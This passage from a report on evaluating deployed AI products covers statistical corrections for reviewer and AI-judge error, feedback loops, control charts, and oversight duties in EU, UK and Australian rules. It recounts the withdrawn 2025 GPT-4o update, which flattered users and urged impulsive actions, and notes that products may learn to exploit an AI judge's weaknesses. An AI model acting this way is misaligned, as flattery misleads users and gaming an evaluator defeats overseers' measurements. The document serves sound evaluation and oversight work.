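Suppose that 2% of the 20,000 drafts are faulty, and that reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. They catch 280 of the 400 faulty drafts, but also mark 392 of the 19,600 sound ones as faulty. They therefore flag 672 drafts, or 3.36% of the total, and only 42% of those are faulty. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.0336 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.68 is 0.02, but it doesn't identify which 280 of the 672 flagged drafts are faulty.

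Reviewers like these overstate the fault rate when the true rate is below 6.25% and understate it when the true rate is higher. At 6.25%, their two kinds of mistake cancel out. So if a product improves from 10% faulty to 2%, the reported rate falls only from 8.8% to 3.4%.

When faults are rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the agency assumes a specificity of 0.98 and reports a fault rate of 2%. If the reviewers' specificity is really 0.97, the true rate is 0.5%, and if it is 0.99, the true rate is 3.4%. A ten-point error in sensitivity would move the estimate by only about 0.3 points. The agency can measure sensitivity with seeded faults, but to measure specificity it needs outputs it knows to be sound, and about 750 of them to measure 0.98 to within a point.

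*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Youden's J, is small. J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the faults. At 0, the formula divides by zero, and no correction is possible because the verdicts contain no information about the faults.

Error rates measured on one set of outputs may also not hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for an AI judge that decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge correctly recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. But none of the test pairs came from two human reviewers, and the paper calls it a "plausible but untested assumption" that the judge's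 error rates were the same for such pairs. Even for the kinds of pairs tested, 91 out of 94 is compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, and an agency should do the same.

### What an AI judge adds

AI judges are attractive mainly because they can grade everything. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 for three people to judge 200 examples each, or about $6 a verdict. Grading 7,000 examples with GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, cost around $15, or a fifth of a cent per example.

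The AI judges agreed with the human annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Across five AI models, agreement with the majority of the three annotators ranged from 76.5% to 83.0%, with GPT-5 highest. Each annotator's agreement with the others ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%. A small open model that the researchers trained to imitate GPT-5 reached 80.5%. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) makes a similar comparison for research proposals, between how well AI judges agree with a human panel and how well individual reviewers do.

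That measure can mislead an agency whose product is seldom wrong. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 83.7% of the examples that had a critical failure and 82.4% of those that didn't. Critical failures were common in that study, but only 2% of the agency's 20,000 drafts are faulty. A judge with the same error rates would flag about 3,800 drafts, and more than nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. The judge would still be useful for choosing which drafts people should read first, but its raw count would greatly overestimate the fault rate.

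### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines an AI judge's verdicts on many outputs with people's verdicts on a few. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* attributes it to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. For the benefits agency, it would work like this:

1. The AI judge grades all 20,000 drafts and flags 520 of them, or 2.6%.
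2. A computer picks 400 drafts at random, and people grade these without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The agency compares the two sets of verdicts on those 400. People fail 8 drafts, or 2.0%, and the judge flags 10, or 2.5%, so the judge's rate is 0.5 points too high.
4. The agency subtracts 0.5 from 2.6 and gets an estimate of 2.1%.

In symbols, with $f$ for the judge's verdict, $y$ for the human one (1 for faulty and 0 for sound), $N$ for all outputs and $n$ for the human sample,

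$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the second term. If the judge usually agrees with people, most of the differences are zero and their average is precise. Suppose 7 of the judge's 10 flags in the sample match the people's. Then there are only four disagreements, and the simple 95% interval is 2.1% ± 1.0 points. With the human verdicts alone, the interval would be 2.0% ± 1.4 points, and the agency would have to read nearly twice as many drafts to narrow it to ± 1.0.

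A judge that raises many false alarms can make the estimate worse than using no judge, as the second column below shows. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a version that fixes this by first converting each of the judge's verdicts into the share of such outputs that people fail. In the example, people failed 7 of the 10 drafts that the judge flagged and 1 of the 390 that it passed. So the 520 flagged drafts should include about 364 faulty ones, and the other 19,480 about 50, for an overall fault rate of 2.1%. A related version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. For yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, PPI++ and the conversion method are practically equivalent.

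| | Careful judge | Judge with many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all drafts flagged | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Flags among the 400 that people read | 10 | 19 |
| Flags that people agreed with | 7 | 7 |
| Human verdicts alone | 2.0% ± 1.4 | 2.0% ± 1.4 |
| Basic method | 2.1% ± 1.0 | 2.25% ± 1.7 |
| Refined method | 2.1% ± 0.9 | 2.1% ± 1.1 |

These methods adjust the AI judge's results towards the human verdicts, so they don't remove errors in those verdicts. If the verdicts come from the reviewers who report 3.36% when the true rate is 2%, the estimate will also be about 3.36%, with a narrower interval around the wrong number. The agency still has to correct for the reviewers' mistakes.

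It also needs a new human sample for each version of the product, because the second term measures the judge's bias on that version's outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to need fewer human samples. Once people have measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the agency can use those figures for other products, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates there. Experiments on AI judges give reason to doubt that these rates stay the same across products.

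### Errors that AI judges miss

*CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) tests AI judges for a technical support assistant at Dell. Each judge compares an answer with a reference answer, but the nearest reference is usually about another customer's case, so a correct answer should follow the same procedure but contain different case numbers and dates.

The researchers made 246 test answers, some sound and some with a planted error. A standard judge that compared each answer literally with the reference penalised all of them, including 50 correct answers about a different case. Giving it the facts of the actual case didn't help. The researchers measured a judge's quality as the share of faulty answers it penalised minus the share of sound ones it penalised, which is equivalent to Youden's J. This judge scored zero. According to the paper, the company's live monitoring had been working this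 way.

Chhabra and colleagues then told the judge to treat the reference as an example of the right procedure and to check factual details against the actual case. The new judge penalised none of the 50 correct answers and caught all 50 answers that contradicted a known fact. But it caught only 10 of the 50 answers with a procedural error. All 10 were among the 26 with missing steps, and it caught none of the 10 reversed conditions or 14 wrong policies. Each time it missed an error, it gave the reason that nothing in the answer contradicted the facts of the case. In the benefits agency, such a judge might pass a letter that gets every date right but sends the claimant to the tribunal before the compulsory internal review.

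Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. An explicit rule about when to rely on the reference made no measurable difference. Two AI annotators and an AI adjudicator, which were given written guidelines with a worked example of this exact mistake, together caught 3 of 10 procedural errors. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that checking each step against the reference separately might work better. The test has limits. Its answers came from only ten starting cases, the main judge was an open model weaker than the current best, and the share of procedural errors caught was 10% in an earlier version of the test. A comparison with human experts is still to come.

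These results show why a judge's sensitivity may not carry over when the mix of faults changes. If 80% of a product's faults are contradictions and 20% are procedural, this judge will catch 84% of them. If an update reverses those shares, the judge will catch 36%. An agency that kept using the 84% figure would report an improvement only because its product had started to make a different kind of mistake.

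AI judges did worse still on the research proposals in *TASTE*. On 92 pairs with a clear human preference, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the models are hard to rank.

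Baig and colleagues traced some of the failures to two biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Contrary to the rubric, models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got most of the other 18 wrong. An agency can reduce the order effect by showing the judge each pair in both orders, or by having it grade one output at a time.

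A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had limited reasoning and no web search. The objection has some force, because Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning. But reviewers of deployed products rarely get more than ten minutes per output.

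### Whether people should remain the standard

All of these comparisons treat the human verdict as correct, so a judge that is better than people scores lower than it should. Suppose a perfect AI judge graded the 20,000 drafts, of which reviewers flagged 672. It would flag the 400 faulty drafts, only 280 of which the reviewers also flagged. Measured against the reviewers, its sensitivity would be 42% (280 of 672), and its other 120 flags would count as false alarms.

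Baig and colleagues argue that there is no alternative to human judgement for the tasks that are hardest to verify, and that it is best to rely on cases where people agree. Using only those cases makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes contested cases, where a better judge would help most, and it doesn't remove mistakes that people share. *TasteVal* (2026), another test of research judgement, has domain experts set a baseline on its tasks. Because the experts' results are not the answer key, a model can outperform them. When experts' answers are the answer key and nobody has checked who was right, a model's disagreement with them is weak evidence of bad judgement.

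A record can settle many faults, so the agency doesn't have to choose between people and models for those. For example, the decision notice determines the correct appeal deadline, and if a model reads the notice more reliably than tired staff do, the model's judgment is the better measurement. Other rubric items are about people, such as whether a claimant could act on the letter without phoning. A model may predict the answer well, but its prediction is right only if it matches what claimants actually understand.

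There are also reasons to keep having people review a sample after an AI judge has proved more accurate on average. A judge built on the same model as the product may make the same mistakes. If the supplier trains the product to score well with the judge, as Chang and colleagues did, the product may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the accuracy measured beforehand will no longer apply.

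To find out whether people or the model are more accurate, the agency needs to check only the outputs on which they disagree, since the others count equally for both. In the example, they disagree on 512 outputs. An expert could take a random 100 of those, check each against the claimant's file without knowing which verdict came from the model, and count how often each side was right.

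## Using reviewers' corrections to change and monitor the product

If a clerk corrects the appeal deadline from 14 March to 7 March before posting the letter, that claimant gets the right date. But the assistant will keep making the mistake unless the correction reaches someone who can change the assistant, with enough detail to find the cause.

### From one edit to a changed product

The agency should record the original draft, the edited letter and the reason for the edit, such as "deadline runs from the decision date, see decision notice". It should also record the version of the assistant that wrote the draft and the documents it consulted, since both may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

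*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 customer support staff made notes on more than 5,000 cases. They recorded which of two suggested replies was better, whether they used it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what information was missing. Checks agreed with the notes on missing information 76.5% of the time when staff made them during the case, and 63.9% when they made them afterwards. Timing made little difference for the other notes.

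The next step is to group similar faults. Suppose the agency collects 60 corrected deadlines in a month, and every wrong date is about a week late. An analyst checks which documents the assistant used and finds an old guidance page, under which the deadline runs from the day the claimant receives the notice.

The right repair depends on what caused the mistake. If the mistake is in the assistant's instructions, the supplier can rewrite them. Here the agency should replace the guidance page. It could also add a filter that compares the date in each draft with the decision notice and holds back any drafts that don't match. Retraining the model would be slower and would leave the old page in place, where it could cause the same mistake again.

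Faults that look the same to users can have different causes. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) studied 495 thumbs-down ratings of an assistant for NVIDIA's staff. The assistant failed to answer a question about vacation days in Canada because it sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. It failed to answer another about the "RESS planning team" because it expanded RESS to "Resource" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". The team could tell the two causes apart because the software logged every step. But these two kinds of error accounted for only about 8% of the thumbs-down ratings, and finding them took a lot of checking. An AI judge flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong component, but only 32 of them had been.

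After the repair, the agency adds the case to a set of tests that it reruns at every update. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* advises retesting whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes, and tracking versions so that a team can reproduce a fault. Even a change meant to improve the product can cause new faults, as the title of *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests. Shukla and colleagues also recommend releasing changes to a small group of users first and having a procedure for restoring the old version.

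Finally, someone has to confirm that the repair works on new letters. Suppose 300 of the month's 1,000 appeal letters had the wrong deadline before the repair. If the auditor reads 50 new appeal letters and finds no wrong deadlines, the rate is probably below 6%, so the repair has clearly helped. He should also read some other letters, in case the new guidance page has caused errors in them.

### Edits that teach the wrong lesson

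A supplier that trains its model on edited letters without first analysing the edits may teach it to state facts it cannot check. Suppose a clerk checks the payment system and adds to a draft that the claimant's missing payment went out yesterday. The assistant had no access to that system, so a model trained on such edits could learn to tell claimants that their payments have gone out, whether or not they have.

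In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical consultations. They estimated that more than 45% of the notes clinicians had edited contained at least one addition or change that the model's inputs didn't support. They then trained three small open models on edited hospital summaries. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to clinicians' own on several measures, but it also increased unsupported content. When the researchers first removed unsupported edits and edits that reflected personal style, the models kept much of the gain and stayed largely faithful to their sources.

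Because real edits are confidential, the training experiment used edits that GPT-5.5 simulated from real hospital records. Nurse practitioners judged a sample of 25 and found them all reasonable. The experiment is good evidence that raw edits can teach a model to invent things, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a particular product.

How much people edit also depends on more than the number of faults in the draft. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors put more effort into correcting and rewriting notes that face closer billing or legal scrutiny. Some people also edit far more than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified 28 high-intensity editors, 13.5% of the total, who probably restructured whole drafts. Training the product on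 every edit would give these editors' habits extra weight.

An unsupported edit can still lead to an improvement. If clerks keep adding payment dates, the assistant may need access to the payment system.

### Why a repaired case can't measure the repair

The auditor's sample of 400 drafts contained 8 faulty ones, or 2%. Suppose the supplier repairs the causes, reruns the same 400 cases and gets no faults. This result can't be used to estimate the new version's fault rate, because the supplier kept working until these particular cases came out right. If the repairs also fixed half of the faulty drafts outside the sample, the true rate is about 1%. The rule of three would put it below 0.75%, but that rule assumes a random sample of the new version's drafts.

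The new version can also look better by chance. If the assistant gets a certain case wrong half the time, a rerun will produce a correct letter half the time, even if nobody has fixed anything.

The solution is to hold back part of the sample before anyone studies it. The auditor draws 800 cases at random, gives the supplier 400 to work on and keeps the other 400 secret. When a new version of the product arrives, the auditor uses it to redraft the letters for the secret cases. Reviewers grade the old and new drafts without knowing which version wrote each one.

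A held-back sample becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the supplier submits 20 versions that all have a true fault rate of 2%, and picks the one that does best on the 400 secret cases. By luck alone, that version will typically have only about 3 faults, or 0.75%. The auditor should therefore limit how often the supplier can test against the sample, and replace the sample once it has influenced a choice between versions. The agency also has to keep sampling new letters, because the questions claimants ask will change.

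### Measured gains at Airbnb and NVIDIA

Zhao and colleagues trained Airbnb's models on the earliest 90% of the data and tested them on the latest 10%. After training on the staff's notes, the system's search found 71% of the relevant documents among its top 75 results, up from 63%. The share of correct replies rose from 85.1% to 88.2%. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new model's reply 60% of the time and the old model's 33%. Staff also adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions. Updating the models from reviews had previously taken the company three months, and the pilot cut this to weeks.

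Collecting the notes during live work explains only part of the improvement. A model trained on reviews done separately from live work reached 86.8% correct replies, about halfway between the other two figures. The test cases came from the live system, which may also have favoured the model trained on live notes. The results are still fairly good evidence that review data can improve a deployed product, because the tests used later cases and staff accepted more of the suggestions.

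The evidence from NVIDIA is weaker. To reduce mistakes in rephrasing questions, Shukla and colleagues took four real examples of these mistakes and had a model generate 5,000 similar ones. They trained a smaller model on 80% of these, and it scored 77.5% accuracy on the test portion, compared with 73.8% for the larger model it replaced. But the training and test questions were all based on the same four examples, so the test doesn't measure how well the new model handles other questions. The test portion also had only about 500 questions, so the 3.7-point gain could be partly or wholly due to chance.

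NVIDIA's other repair was a small model trained to send questions to the right component. It matched the old model's 96% accuracy and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Only 32 of the 761 examples collected to train it were corrections.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training on reviewers' preferences can improve one quality of a product at the expense of another. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on replies that staff had rated better or much better, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for matching the citations people chose fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that staff had also adopted raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but increased the citation score to 0.137.

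OpenAI had a much larger problem of this kind in April 2025, when it released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In the relevant stage of training, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can also favour agreeable answers. For example, a user who is furious with a colleague may well like a reply that agrees the colleague is impossible and helps draft a resignation letter.

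OpenAI thinks this signal, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update then generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's written standard discouraged it. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive test results, and it decided to launch the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

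The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both used thumbs ratings. If users rate flattering answers highly, a model trained on their ratings becomes more flattering and then scores well with the next group of users too. Unlike the similar problem of reusing repaired cases, this one can't be solved with a fresh sample, because the measure itself is biased, and a larger sample would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

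Expert testers had a better standard because they were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. But they had only a vague impression that something was wrong, while the figures were favourable. Applying a rubric line such as "Does the reply support a plan that the user should reconsider?" to a few hundred conversations could have replaced that impression with a fault rate. A benefits agency would do well to give its reviewers a box for "something is wrong but the rubric doesn't cover it", and to add a rubric line when the same concern comes up repeatedly.

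User feedback helped to reveal the problem within days of the release, so user ratings can still be useful. The case also doesn't prove that trained reviewers usually notice what users miss. OpenAI published its account about a week after the release, gave no figures and called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

OpenAI said it would treat faults such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testing more weight, consider a trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

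### Raw drafts and edited letters

If staff edit an assistant's drafts, the agency needs separate fault rates for the drafts and for the letters it sends, because the two rates can differ widely. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The two rates can also change by different amounts. Suppose an update reduces the fault rate in drafts from 5% to 3%, but staff come to trust the assistant more and catch only 20% of faults instead of 50%. The fault rate in letters then falls only from 2.5% to 2.4%. An agency that measured only the letters would conclude that the update had failed, and one that measured only the drafts would think claimants were much better off.

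In some uses, people and the product correct each other. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 clinic visits in Kenya during which an AI tool commented on clinicians' notes. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and the clinicians adopted all or part of it in 67 (4.6%). But there was a safety concern in 547 of the notes before the tool commented, and its advice removed or reduced the risk in 118 of them. Follow-up reviews found that the harmful advice hadn't led to bad outcomes for patients. Reviewers couldn't have told from the final records alone how much of the remaining risk came from the tool.

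To measure the drafts fairly, reviewers have to judge them as if nobody would edit them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* asked doctors how much harm each error could cause if it stayed in the note, and separately tracked the share of text that doctors edited.

### Watching the fault rate over time

The fault rate in a weekly sample will go up and down even if nothing changes. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which factories have long used to separate ordinary variation from a real change. The agency plots the fault rate each week and investigates if it goes above a limit. A common limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate. If $p_0$ is the normal fault rate and $n$ is the number of drafts read each week,

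$$\text{limit} = p_0 + 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

With a normal fault rate of 2%, the limit for a weekly sample of 100 is 6.2%, so 7 faults set off the alarm. For a sample of 400, the limit is 4.1%, so it takes 17 faults.

Suppose the true rate then doubles to 4%. A sample of 100 has only an 11% chance each week of containing 7 or more faults, so the alarm takes about nine weeks on average. About one time in ten, it takes more than 20 weeks. A sample of 400 has a 43% chance each week of reaching its limit, so the average wait is between two and three weeks.

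| Weekly sample and rule | Reading time per week | Average wait after a rise from 2% to 4% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drafts, three standard deviations | 5 hours | 9.4 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 100 drafts, with the extra rule described below | 5 hours | 5.4 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 400 drafts, three standard deviations | 20 hours | 2.3 weeks | 5.7 years |

The assistant writes about 4,600 drafts a week, so a doubling of the fault rate adds roughly 92 faulty ones. About 870 extra faulty drafts would accumulate before the alarm with a sample of 100, compared with about 210 with a sample of 400. Whether this reduction is worth 15 more hours of reading a week depends on how serious the faults are. Large changes are much easier to detect. If the fault rate jumped to 10%, even a sample of 100 would set off the alarm in the first week 88% of the time.

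Adding a second rule can shorten the wait. Foox, Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks*, also raised an alarm when two out of three consecutive results were more than two standard deviations from normal, on the same side. For the agency's sample of 100, that means at least 5 faults in two weeks out of three. Adding this rule cuts the wait from about nine weeks to about five but doubles the frequency of false alarms, as the table shows. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of control chart rules, warns that each added rule increases the risk of false alarms and advises choosing the rules before collecting data.

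Feng and colleagues also describe a cumulative sum chart, which adds up how far each week's result exceeds an allowance, so a run of slightly bad weeks can set off the alarm. Correcting an AI judge's verdicts with a small human sample can also help. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that combining a limited number of human labels with a model's labels shortened the time to an alarm in tests on a question-answering model.

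Repeating an ordinary significance test whenever new results arrive is a bad substitute for these methods, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), such a procedure raised an alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

The three-standard-deviation chart can't show that a repair worked when faults are this rare. A limit three standard deviations below 2% would be less than zero for either sample size, so even a week with no faults wouldn't fall below it.

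An alarm also doesn't show what has changed. Suppose 10% of appeal letters and 1.6% of other letters are faulty. If appeals grow from 5% to 25% of the drafts, the overall fault rate rises from 2% to 3.7%, although the assistant is no worse at either kind of letter. Comparing the fault rate for each kind separately would make this clear.

The reviewers may have changed instead, for example because supervisors reworded the rubric or someone updated the AI judge. *Who Drifted* proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs with human verdicts and having the current judge regrade them regularly. Since those outputs never change, any shift in the grades must come from the judge. The agency can check its human auditors in much the same way, by mixing a few old letters into their weekly sample.

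### When to review more

Some events justify extra review even if no alarm has gone off. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* lists changes in patients, equipment, software and disease frequency as reasons a medical AI tool might start to fail, and recommends more frequent audits for riskier tools.

The most obvious time for extra checks is after a model update. In the first week, the agency should rerun its tests of old faults and read a larger sample of new letters. But the customer may not know about an update unless the contract requires notice of changes. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, suggests asking the model the same forced-choice questions over time and treating changes in its answers as a sign of a possible update. Harada tried this with ChatGPT 5.4 on a single day, which can establish a baseline but can't show whether the method would detect a real change.

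*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the search system, the connected tools and the rules on what the product should refuse, as well as the model, among the parts that can change. Replacing the guidance page on appeal deadlines should therefore prompt extra review too.

A new user group will make up only a small part of the weekly sample at first, so it needs its own sample. If the agency extends the assistant to disability benefits, the auditor could read 200 of those letters in the first month.

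When several complaints concern the same problem, reviewers should read similar letters. If five claimants complain in one week about appeal deadlines, for example, the auditor can read 50 recent appeal letters. The auditor should keep these letters out of the control chart because they aren't a random sample.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* mentions further audits, falling back on another system and suspending a single feature as possible responses to a bad result. If the assistant gets deadlines wrong, the agency could have staff write appeal letters until the supplier finds the cause, while the assistant continues to draft the rest.

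## What laws and model contracts ask of suppliers

Whether a supplier has to look for the cause of a wrong deadline, or read any letters at all, depends on the law and the contract. Lawyers often write of "human oversight", a phrase that can stand for four different duties:

- building a product that people can oversee, such as one that shows staff each draft, lets them edit it and has an off switch
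- supplying reviewers, meaning trained people who examine outputs
- testing by human review, in which people grade a sample of outputs to measure how well the product works
- reporting the results to the other party

A supplier can owe one of these without owing the others. A good editing screen and an off switch make the benefits assistant easy to oversee even if nobody at the supplier reads a letter. A supplier could also provide a team that corrects drafts but doesn't count the faults, or send the agency monthly reports based entirely on automated tests.

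### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, divides oversight between the supplier and the customer (usually the "provider" and the "deployer" in the Act's terms). Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. The supplier can build some oversight measures into the product and specify others for the customer to carry out.

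Article 26 then requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. So under the Act, the customer supplies the reviewers.

The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A product that scores job applicants would generally come under Articles 14 and 26. The benefits assistant probably would too if it recommended whether to pay a claim, but probably not if it only answered questions.

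The Act requires at least two reviewers for one kind of system, AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as images of their faces. The customer generally mustn't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for some police and border uses. This is approval review, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to count how often the reviewers reject a match.

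Article 72 comes closer to a duty to test. The supplier must have a written monitoring plan and a system that actively collects and analyses data on the product's performance throughout its life. Some of the data can come from customers, whom Article 26 requires to monitor the product and pass relevant information to the supplier. But neither article specifies a method. A supplier that analysed error logs and complaints could plausibly argue that it was complying, even though it couldn't work out a fault rate from them.

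These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should follow the same timetable.

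### Two rules that already apply

Article 50 of the AI Act gives organisations a reason to review AI-written text before they publish it. Since August 2026, organisations that publish such text to inform the public about matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI produced it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

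The benefits agency could use this exemption for a web page explaining a new disability payment. A letter to one claimant isn't published, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Article 50 doesn't set a standard for how thorough the review must be or require the reviewer to record faults.

In the UK, people can also ask for human review after certain decisions. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has been in force since February 2026. It applies to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and are made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation responsible for the decision, normally the customer, must inform the person about it. It must also let them comment on the decision, contest it and have a human intervene.

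If the agency's software stops a payment automatically, Article 22C doesn't require a person to check the decision first, although stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The claimant can have a person review the decision afterwards. This review can correct an individual decision but, like complaints, it can't establish the software's fault rate.

The word "meaningful" also matters for approval review. If a clerk takes only a few seconds to review each recommendation to stop a payment and approves them all, her involvement may not be meaningful. The agency would then owe claimants the Article 22C safeguards even though a person signed off each decision. The customer therefore has a legal reason to find out whether its reviewers notice faults. The duty falls on the customer, but it may need the supplier's help, for example to show the reviewer which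 facts led to the recommendation.

### The Australian template, clause by clause

A contract can be more exact than a statute because the parties know what the product is for. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association, published a set of model AI clauses in 2023. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, dated October 2025, is a detailed example for Australian public bodies. The template is guidance, so its clauses bind a supplier only once they are in a signed contract.

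The template contains two alternative sets of AI clauses, one for off-the-shelf products that the customer refines and monitors itself, and another for products that the supplier also configures or builds for the customer.

#### Human oversight: clauses 39.1 and 45.1

Clause 39.1, for off-the-shelf products, requires the supplier to ensure that people can effectively oversee and monitor the system. Clause 45.1, for configured and bespoke products, makes this a design requirement and adds any measures in the customer's specification. Both closely follow Article 14 of the AI Act, including its wording that a person should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output.

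Under both clauses, the supplier's staff "responsible for human oversight" must understand the system's limits and be able to detect anomalies. Neither clause sets how many such staff there must be or what they must read, so a supplier with one engineer watching a dashboard could argue that it complied. Clause 39.1 also excludes oversight of the customer's own refinements.

Clause 45.1 also requires the supplier to give the customer's reviewers information and guidance, including a warning about over-relying on outputs. The equivalent part of clause 39.1 is optional and leaves out the warning.

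A note to clause 45.1 suggests extra features the customer could specify, such as on-screen reminders to think critically, or several outputs from which the user picks the most accurate. Several drafts might help with tone, but they may not reliably protect against a wrong deadline, since every draft could contain the same error.

#### Testing and monitoring: clauses 40.2 and 46.2

Under clause 40.2, the supplier of an off-the-shelf product must test and monitor it in line with the Australian Government's AI technical standard and best industry practice. The testing must identify outputs that may be biased, discriminatory or harmful, except those "solely based on Buyer AI Inputs and configurations".

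For the benefits agency, that exception could remove much of the clause's value. The assistant answers questions the agency passes on, using guidance pages the agency has chosen. If an outdated page leads to a wrong deadline, the supplier could argue that the fault falls within the exception. The agency could reply that the output wasn't "solely" based on its inputs because the supplier's model wrote the letter. Both sides would be better off settling this before signing.

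Clause 46.2 has no such exception. The customer fills in how often the supplier must test, and the tests must ensure that the product is fit for its intended use. Optional wording adds a duty to identify hallucinations or drift. The supplier must also test the product in the customer's systems if the customer asks. Both clauses allow the customer to run its own tests.

Neither clause mentions people grading outputs. The template defines AI incidents, AI hazards and acceptance testing, but not human oversight or human review. The technical standard doesn't clearly call for human grading either, because it has agencies test human oversight itself and favours automated testing. A supplier that ran only automated tests could reasonably claim to have met either clause, unless best industry practice for its kind of product includes human grading.

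The template leaves the choice of who checks outputs to the customer's specification. A guidance note in the set for configured and bespoke products lists 14 matters that the specification should cover, including who is responsible for verifying the outputs. But under the template, guidance notes have no legal effect. If the parties overlook this item, they can sign a long contract about oversight without naming anyone to check the outputs.

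#### Reports and logs: clause 48.1

Clause 48.1 would oblige the supplier to report on its testing every three months, or at another interval the parties choose. The report would cover the methods and metrics, the result of each test case, how stable the product's performance was, the root causes of failures and any recommended repairs. This list would suit a human test review well, but the clause is optional and appears only in the set for configured and bespoke products.

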